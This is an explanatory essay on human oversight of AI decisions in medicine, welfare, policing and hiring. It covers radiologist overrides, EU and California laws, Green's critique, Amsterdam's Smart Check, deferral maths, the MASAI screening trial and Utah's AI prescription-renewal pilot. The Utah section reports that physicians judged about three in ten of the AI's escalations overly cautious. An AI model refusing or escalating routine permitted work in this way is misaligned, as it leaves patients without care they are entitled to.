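Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system learned from and the cases it is used on. For instance, a sepsis model trained on data from a city hospital may be used on farm workers with heatstroke and still produce confident scores. Supporters of human decisions expect an experienced person to notice that something is wrong.

The World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment* cites a study of more than 32,000 scans in which radiologists overrode an AI tool about 2% of the time and were right in nearly nine out of ten of those cases. Of roughly 640 overrides, perhaps 570 corrected the AI and 70 replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. By the previous section's algebra, these radiologists clearly improved on the tool.

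The nine-in-ten figure measures how often radiologists were right when they overrode the tool, but not how many of the tool's errors they caught. If the tool missed a blood clot and the radiologist agreed with it, the scan doesn't count as an override. The figure also doesn't show that the scans were unusual, because a tool can miss an ordinary clot. The article is an opinion piece and identifies the tool only as FDA-cleared. It also cites a review in which wrong advice from a machine increased people's incorrect decisions by about a quarter.

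Software can detect some unusual patients itself. The sepsis model that withholds its prediction for unfamiliar patients applies the same check at any hour. Doctors' experience is limited too, and a doctor who has never seen a rare disease may mistake it for a common one. But software can only identify a patient as unusual from the things it measures. If a lab has swapped two patients' blood samples, both sets of results may look normal, and the person at the bedside has a better chance of noticing that they don't fit the patient.

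### What the public says it wants

In December 2022, the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, asked 11,004 US adults how they would feel if their own health care provider relied on AI to do things like diagnose disease and recommend treatments. Of these, 60% said they would be uncomfortable and 39% comfortable. Fear of errors can't explain all of the discomfort, because 40% thought AI would reduce the number of mistakes providers make, while 27% thought it would increase them. Pew did not specify whether the provider would still make the final decision.

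Pew found that 71% of respondents opposed AI making final hiring decisions, while 7% favoured it. Fewer opposed AI reviewing job applications (41%), and 28% favoured it. Nearly half (47%) expected AI to do better than people at evaluating all applicants in the same way, while 15% expected it to do worse.

Pew collected these answers nearly four years ago, within three weeks of ChatGPT's release, and opinion may have changed since. Earlier experiments in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge, 2019) suggest that patients care more about who has the final say than about whether a computer is involved. In one, the researchers offered students a free stress assessment, which they described as equally accurate whether a doctor or a computer carried it out. 40% signed up when it was a doctor, compared with 26% when it was a computer. In a later experiment,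 the reluctance went away when the computer only supported a doctor's decision.

Preferences like these are a good reason to offer people a human decision-maker, but they aren't evidence that a human decides better. The preferences of patients who would rather have the computer decide also count.

### Laws that require a person

Several laws now put this view into practice, but they ask very different things of the person involved.

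| Law | Decisions covered | What the person must do | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 (EU) | Fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Make the decision or, where the law allows automation, step in on request | May 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 14 (EU) | High-risk uses, including hiring and policing | Oversee the system, with the power to disregard, reverse or stop it | December 2027 or August 2028 |
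| SB 1120 (California) | Health insurers' decisions on medical necessity | Decide, as a licensed clinician, after considering the patient's own circumstances | January 2025 |
| AB 1979 (California) | Care that uses clinical decision support | Remain able to use independent judgement | Signed September 2026 |
| SB 947 (California) | Discipline and firing | Corroborate the AI's output with evidence | July 2027 |

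The exceptions in Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, let a company automate a decision if a contract makes it necessary, a specific law authorises it, or the person gives explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result. A company doesn't necessarily avoid Article 22 by having an employee make the final decision. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the EU's top court held that a credit agency's score could itself be an automated decision if a lender drew strongly on it.

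Article 14 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that the person overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, and depart from their output. It generally does not require a person to approve each case. The rule is stricter for identifying people remotely by face: two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though EU or national law can waive this for police. These requirements do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, policing and emergency triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

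For the insurance decisions it covers, California's SB 1120 goes further and bars AI from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. The clinician who decides must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history. The AMA wants similar rules applied more widely, and in June 2026 it adopted a policy against using autonomous AI in place of physician review of coverage.

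AB 1979 became weaker as it passed through the legislature. According to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026), the April version prohibited basing a clinical decision solely on decision-support output and required a professional to exercise independent judgement when approving a decision. The final law requires hospitals and clinics only to take reasonable steps so that the professional "retains the ability" to exercise that judgement, according to CalMatters' *AB 1979* (2026). Hospitals and clinics could meet that requirement even if a doctor accepted every recommendation. However, the law bars them from letting AI independently perform clinical functions that legally require a licence.

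SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", gives the reviewer the most specific task. An employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. If it relies primarily on one, a person must corroborate the output using the underlying data or other evidence, such as personnel files or witness interviews. If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, or finds it misleading, the employer can't use it. The employer must also tell the worker in writing that it relied on such a system and that a person corroborated the output. The National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* notes that the law doesn't define "primarily relies", though the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the software or that it followed the rules. The civil penalty is $500 per violation.

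The act does not cover hiring, so it would give a jobseeker in Derek Mobley's position no right to a human reviewer. A broader bill that Newsom vetoed in 2025 would have covered hiring and promotion too, according to the National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. He objected that it required businesses using "even the most innocuous tools" to give notice, HR Dive reported.

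## The view that human review is not enough and some uses should be refused

Laws that require human oversight rely on a person to notice when the software is wrong. Ben Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that people mostly can't do that. He also thinks the requirement does harm, because supervision makes a flawed system look acceptable. On this view, institutions have to protect people earlier, by deciding whether to use a system at all, and they should refuse some uses however good the software becomes.

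### Oversight that people can't perform

Green, then at the University of Michigan, collected 41 laws, bills, guidelines, court rulings and manuals on human oversight of the algorithms governments use. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machine, as the GDPR does. Fourteen stressed officials' discretion to depart from the algorithm's output, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement.

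He argues that none of these wordings provides the protection it is meant to. An agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone click "approve", though the SCHUFA ruling later narrowed that loophole in the EU. Discretion helps only if officials use it well. Police in London judged a live face recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. US judges with access to risk scores often overrode advice to release defendants, and they were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it, and explaining an algorithm's output can make people trust wrong advice more.

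Green thinks human review of algorithms is inherently difficult. An agency buys an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff, then asks the same staff to find its mistakes, which is harder than making the predictions.

Green's second criticism is that oversight rules are used to excuse bad systems. His main example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a defendant is to be arrested again, provided they used their own discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out a contradiction in this reasoning. Courts have no use for a score that may never change a sentence, but a score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, and then the court's worries about error and bias apply in full.

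The claim that people can't oversee algorithms is too strong as a general rule. Green himself cites child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of a screening tool's errors, and the radiologists in the previous section were usually right when they overrode their tool. By the earlier algebra, even a middling reviewer improves a mediocre system, so review could make an otherwise unacceptable system acceptable. Green's evidence also predates the spread of LLMs. But he is right that most of the laws he surveyed rested on the assumption that review works, and his alternative would mainly make agencies prove it.

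### What Green would require

Under Green's proposal, an agency must justify an algorithm in writing before using it for high-stakes decisions. The agency checks whether the use should never be allowed. If the use is permissible, the agency asks how far the decision depends on individual judgement and whether the algorithm has passed open tests of accuracy and fairness.

Green is less hostile to automation than his paper's title suggests. He would let software do most or all of the deciding when a decision needs little judgement and the algorithm has passed its tests. He would leave the decision entirely to people when it needs a lot of judgement and the algorithm is unreliable. In mixed cases, he would have people decide alone unless research shows that the algorithm improves their decisions.

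If the plan is for people and software to work together, the agency must also show that the oversight works. It would run experiments with volunteers, then with the officials who will use the system, and keep tracking overrides after launch. Finally, it would publish the report, which the public or an elected body would have to approve. A similar rule in Cambridge, Massachusetts, has required city departments since 2018 to get the City Council's approval before using surveillance technology.

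### The moral crumple zone

Green also objects that requiring human review lets the people who choose a system shift blame to the people who use it. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false face match, the police chief said that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed" and blamed the investigators, although he had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective may well have been careless, but the chief and the suppliers had chosen the system.

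*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this pattern after the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. When an automated system fails, the person nearest to it takes the blame, despite having had little control over it, and this protects the system's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the water level that mattered, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers reported "human error", and a presidential commission said that without human failures the accident would have been a minor incident. Elish agrees that the operators made it worse, but she argues that the designers of the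 control room and the managers who had put off repairs shaped what the operators could know, and received much less of the blame.

Michelle Mello, a Stanford scholar of health law, has raised the same problem for doctors. Robert Wachter, a physician who writes about AI, relays her question in Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on A Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026). Suppose an AI has been right the last 20 times and its advice reads as though a colleague wrote it. The doctor then follows advice that turns out to be wrong, and the patient sues the doctor. Mello asks whether it is fair to make the doctor the human in the loop in that situation.

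Twenty correct answers in a row are weak grounds for trusting an AI system, because one that is wrong in one case in ten still has a 12% chance of producing them. A careful doctor should therefore keep checking. After 2,000 correct answers, she could reasonably trust the system, and rechecking everything would take time from other patients, but she would still be the one taken to court over its next mistake.

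Liability should arguably fall on whoever had control. It seems fair to hold the doctor responsible if she had the information and time to spot the error and was free to act on it, but unfair if nothing at the bedside could have revealed it. The hospital chose the system, sets her workload and can compare the AI's advice with results across thousands of patients, which no single doctor can do. Releasing doctors from all liability would be a mistake, because it would remove one of their reasons to check the advice.

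Under California law, a hospital or developer can't blame the AI in court but can still argue that the doctor should have caught its mistake. The vetoed AB 2575 would have ruled out that defence.

### The case for refusing some uses

Better review and fairer liability would still leave some uses that critics want governments to give up. They have three main reasons.

Some harms can't be put right afterwards, even if an appeal succeeds years later and the money is returned. Over six years from about 2013, the Dutch government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of cheating the childcare benefits system after using an algorithm to build risk profiles. The accusations put families in debt and pushed some into poverty, and the cabinet resigned over them in 2021.

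People often can't opt out of the AI systems that affect them. A patient who distrusts a clinic's AI can sometimes find another clinic, but a welfare applicant has only one welfare office, and a person walking past a police camera can't refuse to be scanned.

Errors also tend to fall on the same groups. Most of the Dutch parents were migrants or the children of migrants. Suppose, as an invented example, that three agencies each wrongly flag 5% of people. If their errors are unrelated, about one person in 8,000 will be wrongly flagged by all three. If the same characteristics trigger all three systems, as many as one in 20 could be.

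None of these reasons is unique to AI, since police officers and benefits inspectors can also do lasting harm to people who have no choice. The reasons matter most when one system repeats the same mistake across a whole population.

Civil-rights groups have asked governments to ban police face recognition more often than any other use of AI. Green cites calls for a ban by Amnesty International, European Digital Rights and Fight for the Future in 2021. One argument for a ban is that the software makes mistakes. Detroit, the US city with the largest share of Black residents, used software known to be less accurate on Black faces almost exclusively to investigate Black suspects. This argument weakens as the software improves, and the Metropolitan Police's figure of 99.5% correct alerts is a serious counterargument.

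The other argument is about surveillance, and it gets stronger as the software improves, because a more accurate system is better at following people who have done nothing wrong. According to the Metropolitan Police's figures, its cameras scanned roughly 1,500 people for every correct alert. Accuracy tests cannot settle whether an arrest is worth that intrusion, because that is a question about liberty. Several US jurisdictions have answered it by banning police use of the software.

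### The EU's ban on predicting crime, and its limits

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans a few uses of AI. One is live face recognition by police in public places, with three exceptions. Police may use it to look for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to locate suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. A judge or independent authority must approve each use, though in an emergency police can start without approval and apply for it within 24 hours. This ban covers only live recognition, so it would not apply to Britain's searches of custody photographs after a crime, even if Britain were in the EU.

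Article 5 also bans AI that assesses a person's risk of committing a crime "based solely on the profiling of a natural person" or on their personality traits and characteristics. European Commission guidelines give examples. Police may not use age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status to predict who will become a terrorist. A tool that rates children as future offenders because a sibling or friend has a high score is also likely to be illegal.

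The ban is narrow. It does not cover AI that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to the crime. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* lists what else falls outside it:

- predictions about places, such as which streets will see burglaries
- predictions of administrative offences
- assessments of companies, unless they target particular individuals
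- systems used exclusively for national security

Green distrusts the word "solely" in the GDPR, but it has more force in this ban. An agency can't escape the ban just by adding an official who signs off the score. The Commission says that any further element in the assessment must be "real, substantial and meaningful", and facts about an actual crime are the clearest example. Systems that do escape the ban count as high-risk, so the AI Act requires human oversight of them. For most crime prediction, EU law therefore still relies on the safeguard that Green considers weakest.

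A separate ban on social scoring sets similar limits on predicting welfare fraud. A benefits agency may use relevant, lawfully collected data to estimate the likelihood of fraud, but not unrelated facts such as a spouse's nationality or whether the household has an internet connection. Amsterdam tried to build a system of the permitted kind before the AI Act existed.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

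When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can send it to investigators, who may demand bank records or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model meant to replace the caseworker's first screening, so that fewer people would be investigated and more of the investigations would be justified. The city gave its data and several versions of the model to reporters from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw. Their account appears in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the statistics.

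The designers took unusual care. They chose a type of model that let staff inspect how it worked, and gave it 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and previous benefits. They left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. They trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations.

They also had to decide what "fair" meant. The original model gave these results:

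| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on three of the measures, but the last measure shows that it was wrong more often about the Dutch applicants it flagged. The city chose to equalise the second measure because it wanted people in each group to be equally likely to be investigated needlessly. Applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as Western applicants to be investigated needlessly.

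To correct this, the team changed how much each past case counted in training. Cases that had deserved investigation counted for less if the person had a non-Western nationality and for more if the person had a Western one. The team did the reverse for cases that had not deserved investigation. The gap nearly disappeared. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte approved the project. The Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, objected in March 2022 that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and was "disproportionate", since only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. At that base rate, an alert with the 80% sensitivity and specificity of the hospital example would be wrong about nearly nine in ten of the people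 it flagged. The council's worry was sound, although Smart Check's precision should have been better than that because it also looked for serious errors.

The city went ahead and ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model in 2023. The model flagged more people than before and was hardly better than caseworkers at picking out the right people. The bias also returned in the opposite direction. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely than non-Dutch nationals to be wrongly flagged.

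The model flagged too many people because more than half of its training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. This made its threshold too low for ordinary applicants, and raising it would have helped. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, though some of it may be chance, since there were so few applications.

Staff wanted another 12 months to improve the model, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible, stopped the pilot in November 2023. He later said he would have found it "very difficult to justify" a system with so much bias. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

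Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that correcting for nationality could leave or create unfairness towards other groups. Lighthouse Reports found that the correction had widened the gap between full-time parents and other applicants. But one failed model doesn't prove that every such model will fail.

### What refusal leaves in place

When Amsterdam dropped Smart Check, it went back to its caseworkers. The city's analysis had found that these caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than men and non-Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, told reporters that stopping was "a decision to go back to the analog process", with its own biases. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human officials, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically.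 The city promised a report on that bias but has postponed it several times.

This is a strong objection to refusing a system only because it is biased. The same objection arises from the bail study, since a court that rejects a better predictor may keep jailing people who would have returned for their hearings.

Green replies that an agency that rejects an algorithm can still reform the process in other ways. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council said her group had always considered the caseworkers' process discriminatory, and wanted the city to deal with inadequate benefits and burdensome paperwork. De Zwart suggested an algorithm that finds people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied, where a mistake would do far less damage. These options are better than either Smart Check or the old process, but until somebody carries them out, Smart Check should be judged against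 the caseworkers.

### When institutions fail too

Institutions can be as careless as individual reviewers. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its welfare-fraud model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and France's social security agency said it had never audited its model for bias. The Wisconsin court that Green criticises was an institutional check. In Amsterdam, three official or expert reviewers approved Smart Check, while elected councillors learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to launch.

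Green's procedure might not have stopped Smart Check at the start either, because the model had passed the city's tests of fairness and accuracy and failed only when it was used on live applications. A vote by the Participation Council would have stopped it, which is a reason to give the people affected a real say, as Green's public review might do.

Dutch probation officers used a risk tool called OxRec around 44,000 times a year. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that an investigation found the tool misjudged the risk of reoffending in a quarter of cases, relied on outdated data and broke privacy law, and that the justice ministry told the probation service to fix it or stop using it. The European Commission had cited OxRec in its 2025 guidelines as an example of the opportunities crime prediction offers law enforcement.

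An institution's decision affects far more people than a reviewer's. One correct decision by Groot Wassink was enough to protect every later applicant in Amsterdam, whereas a caseworker checking Smart Check's flags would have had to judge each one correctly. An institution's mistakes also affect more people. If OxRec's error rate stayed the same all year, approving it meant that about 11,000 people were misjudged annually.

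## The view that cases should be divided between AI and people

The fourth view is that cases should be sorted one at a time, with AI deciding those it is reliably right about and people deciding the rest. A regulator's decision to ban or approve a system, by contrast, covers every case the system would handle. Supporters of the fourth view need to show that AI and people tend to go wrong on different cases, and that those cases can be identified in advance. They don't need to show that AI is better overall than doctors or recruiters.

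### The deferral rule

Computer scientists call passing a case to a person "deferral". An AI system should defer when

$$p_{\text{person}} \times L + t < p_{\text{AI}} \times L$$

where $p_{\text{person}}$ and $p_{\text{AI}}$ are the chances that the person and the AI would get this case wrong, $L$ is the cost of an error, and $t$ is the cost of the person's time. The left side is the expected cost of giving the case to a person, and the right side is the expected cost of leaving it with the AI.

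Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a hospital has 1,000 scans to read, 700 clear and 300 unclear. The AI misreads 1% of the clear scans and 20% of the unclear ones, while doctors misread 4% and 10%.

| Who reads the scans | Errors on 700 clear scans | Errors on 300 unclear scans | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 7 | 60 | 67 |
| Doctors alone | 28 | 30 | 58 |
| AI reads the clear scans, doctors the unclear ones | 7 | 30 | 37 |

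The AI makes more errors than the doctors overall, but dividing the scans between them leads to fewer errors than using either alone. Doctors prevent 30 errors by reading the 300 unclear scans, or one error for every ten scans. Passing these scans to them is therefore worthwhile if preventing an error is worth more than the time needed for ten readings. Giving doctors the clear scans as well would take more of their time and add 21 errors.

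The rule doesn't always divide the work. If the AI were better on both kinds of scan, it would read them all, as supporters of autonomous AI recommend. Doctors would read them all if they were much better on both.

Dividing cases also avoids having a person and an AI work on every case together, which often produces results no better than one of them working alone. Hindustan Times cites an analysis of 52 studies in which fewer than half of the human-AI teams did better than both the AI alone and the clinicians alone.

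### What breaks the rule

The AI's own confidence score often determines which scans count as clear and which as unclear. If that score were unrelated to whether the AI was right, doctors would in effect receive 300 scans picked at random, and the division would produce about 64 errors, more than doctors make alone.

A partly reliable score can still help. If the AI treated 100 of the 300 unclear scans as clear, the total would rise from 37 to 47. The true figure would probably be higher, because an AI is likely to do especially badly on the scans where its confidence is misplaced.

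Handler describes research by McCoy and colleagues (2025) in which LLMs tended to commit strongly to an answer even when a case was very ambiguous. Newer models may estimate their uncertainty better, but a hospital would still have to check this with its own patients' data, because distribution shift can make a confidence score that was reliable elsewhere misleading.

Doctors may also do worse when they see only hard cases. Reading unclear scans all day is tiring, and a doctor who rarely sees a normal scan may become worse at recognising one. If the doctors' error rate on unclear scans rose from 10% to 17%, the division would produce 58 errors, the same as doctors alone. But doctors with 300 scans instead of 1,000 could spend three times as long on each, which might reduce their errors. A hospital needs to measure its doctors' error rates after the division starts, since the old rates come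 from a different mix of scans.

### The Swedish breast-screening trial

The largest test of a related idea is MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a randomised trial in Sweden. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram there, and radiologists are in short supply. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers assigned nearly 106,000 women to either this standard reading or reading supported by Transpara, an AI system from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical.

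The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Scans scoring 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those scoring 10 went to two, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

Screening with AI found 29% more cancers and cut radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. But this doesn't show how many cancers the radiologists missed, so the main question was how many interval cancers appeared later. These are cancers that screening didn't detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled one. They tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening.

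Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final results.

| Result | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Large interval cancers | 38 | 48 |
| Interval cancers of more aggressive subtypes | 43 | 59 |
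| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

There were 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. This difference, which news reports described as a 12% cut, could easily be due to chance. The results are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers with AI to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more, so the trial met its goal of showing that AI-supported reading was not substantially worse. That is a valuable result, given how much work AI saved.

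The rise in sensitivity is less likely to be chance, but it is hard to interpret. The published percentages imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without. Screening with AI therefore found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer were found afterwards. Many of the other additional cancers may be slow-growing ones that doctors would otherwise have found years later, when treatment is harder. Some may never have harmed the woman, and finding those would still raise the measured sensitivity. Lund University says that most of the additional cancers were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, which fits early detection but doesn't rule out some being harmless.

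In the MASAI trial, at least one radiologist read every mammogram, and only the riskiest scans got a second reading. The trial therefore supports dropping the second reader for most women, but it didn't test whether AI can settle a case alone, even for the scans with the lowest risk scores. It also can't separate the effect of the risk scores from that of the marks on the images.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

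Utah has gone further, at least formally. In October 2025 the state agreed to let Doctronic, a health technology company, use AI to renew prescriptions that a licensed professional had already written, and the programme became public in January 2026. State and federal laws don't technically allow this, but Utah waived its own rules and the FDA signalled that it didn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

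The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out when an AI system can renew a prescription and when it passes the request to a physician. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or label, and the system checks the prescription against pharmacy records. It then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and whether the drug is still working. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the AI approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. If they conflict or the case looks complicated, a physician gets the request. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician.

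Other limits don't depend on the AI's judgement. The AI may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance, and it could originally renew only the 192 drugs on an approved list. Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* reports that Michelle Mello considers most of these drugs low-risk. But the list included both allergy tablets and the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, which can cause serious bleeding. Under the deferral rule, the AI should send a blood thinner renewal to a physician at a much lower level of doubt than an allergy tablet renewal.

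Human review decreases in three phases. A physician checks renewals before they reach the pharmacy for the first 250 patients, and after they reach it for the next 1,000. From then on, a physician checks 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board, which advises the state, learned of the programme only after it had started. In April 2026 the board called for the programme to be suspended immediately, arguing that every refill needs a fresh clinical assessment and that patients could otherwise stay on outdated treatment for months or years (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The state refused because physicians were still approving every renewal (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). The board's objection applies to any division of cases, since somebody has to assess a patient before knowing that the renewal is routine. However,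 Doctronic says in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without contacting the patient. If so, the AI's questions could be more thorough than current practice.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. A second physician reviewed the disagreements, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. The AI declined to renew in the other 28%, and physicians considered about three in ten of the clinical escalations overly cautious.

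In about two of every 100 requests, then, the AI recommended a renewal that neither physician supported. That is encouraging, but the sample was small and the physicians worked for Doctronic. The 97% figure is also likely too high, because a second physician reviewed only disagreements and so couldn't catch a mistake the first had approved. Both physicians relied on the information the AI had gathered, so they would have missed a symptom the patient forgot to mention. The state has started an independent review.

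According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, after about three months the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents but had no robust evidence of benefits. Outside testers had found ways someone might deliberately misuse the system. After seven months the pilot was still in its first phase, so its results up to then provide little evidence of how safe renewals are when no physician approves them first.

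The agreement protects a physician from professional discipline for relying on the AI if their only role was to be named as the prescriber. Injured patients can still sue, and Doctronic has malpractice insurance for the AI. This partly avoids a moral crumple zone, but Mello says the courts haven't yet settled who is liable in such cases.

She also warns that approval of one use quickly leads to more. Utah has since allowed another company to renew some psychiatric drugs, and in October 2026 it announced three further pilots. In one, AI from Nolla Health writes first-time prescriptions for eight topical acne treatments. Physicians check the prescriptions in advance only for the first 100 patients, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026).

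In November 2026 Utah published a draft bill on clinical AI. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), the bill defines meaningful review as a licensed provider evaluating "the specific output for the specific individual" before it reaches the patient. The later phases of these pilots would not meet that definition.

### Insulin doses within a doctor's limits

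UpDoc, an app for adults with type 2 diabetes, divides the work by type of decision. For each patient, a clinician chooses the insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood sugar target and the rule for adjusting the dose. The patient then reports blood sugar readings, meals and symptoms by voice or text, and the app works out the next dose from the clinician's plan. It can also withhold advice or tell the patient to seek help.

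According to Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*, the app uses an LLM for the conversation but a fixed algorithm to calculate the dose, so the same readings always produce the same dose under the same plan. The LLM could still misunderstand a spoken number, but patients can reduce this risk by connecting a blood sugar meter directly to the app.

The FDA cleared UpDoc in December 2025, but its *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* lists no clinical studies. The agency accepted that UpDoc was substantially equivalent to d-Nav, an insulin system it had cleared earlier, and reviewed the software's documentation and tests of whether patients and clinicians could use it safely. UpDoc was only entering its first health systems in June 2026, according to Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026). The closest evidence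 of benefit is the 2023 trial in which people using a voice-based AI reached the right insulin dose much sooner than those receiving ordinary care.

Insulin suits this arrangement because patients keep measuring their blood sugar. A dose that is too high or too low usually shows up within days, and the clinician can change the plan.

### Why arrests and hiring are harder to divide

The deferral rule needs error rates for both the AI and the person, which nobody can calculate without learning the right answers. Breast screening provides most of those answers within a few years. Employers never get them for the applicants they reject (the selective labels problem again), and police rarely learn whether someone they didn't stop was a suspect. Even a court case is an imperfect check on an arrest, because some innocent people plead guilty and prosecutors drop cases against some guilty people.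 A hiring system could repeat all of recruiters' mistakes while being highly confident and agreeing with them nearly every time.

The estimated cost of an error also depends on who estimates it. Suppose that having a recruiter read a CV costs an employer $8 and lowers the chance of a mistake from 20% to 10%. Under the rule, a human should read the CV only if a mistake costs more than $80. An employer with hundreds of good applicants might put the cost of losing one below $80, but the applicant who loses the job would put it far higher. Similarly, a police force that skips human review saves an officer's time, but a person wrongly arrested as a result bears most of the harm.

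One partial solution is to let AI decide only the cases where it would take no action against the person. British live face recognition roughly works this way, since officers review only the matches. An employer could let software advance applicants but require a person to read a CV before rejecting it. If there are only ten interview places, this protects applicants less than it seems to, because each applicant the software advances takes a place from someone else.

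Employers could get some of the missing answers by interviewing a small random sample of the applicants their software would reject, and hiring those who do well. Police can't run the equivalent test, because they would have to arrest people at random to find out who was guilty.

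## Does AI that tests well help patients?

Unlike employers and police forces, hospitals usually learn how their decisions turned out, so medicine is a good place to check whether AI that tests well also helps in practice. LLMs have outscored doctors on written cases, but a correct answer doesn't help a patient if it comes too late or nobody acts on it.

### A sepsis alert that came after the doctors

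Epic released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals used it. Every 15 minutes it recalculated each patient's risk from the hospital record. Epic reported an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.76 to 0.83. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient with the condition than to a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019 and found an AUC of 0.63. The following results are derived from their published totals.

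| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. Most of the septic patients it flagged were already getting timely antibiotics. Only 183 were not, so staff would have had to respond to about 38 alerts for each patient an alert might have helped.

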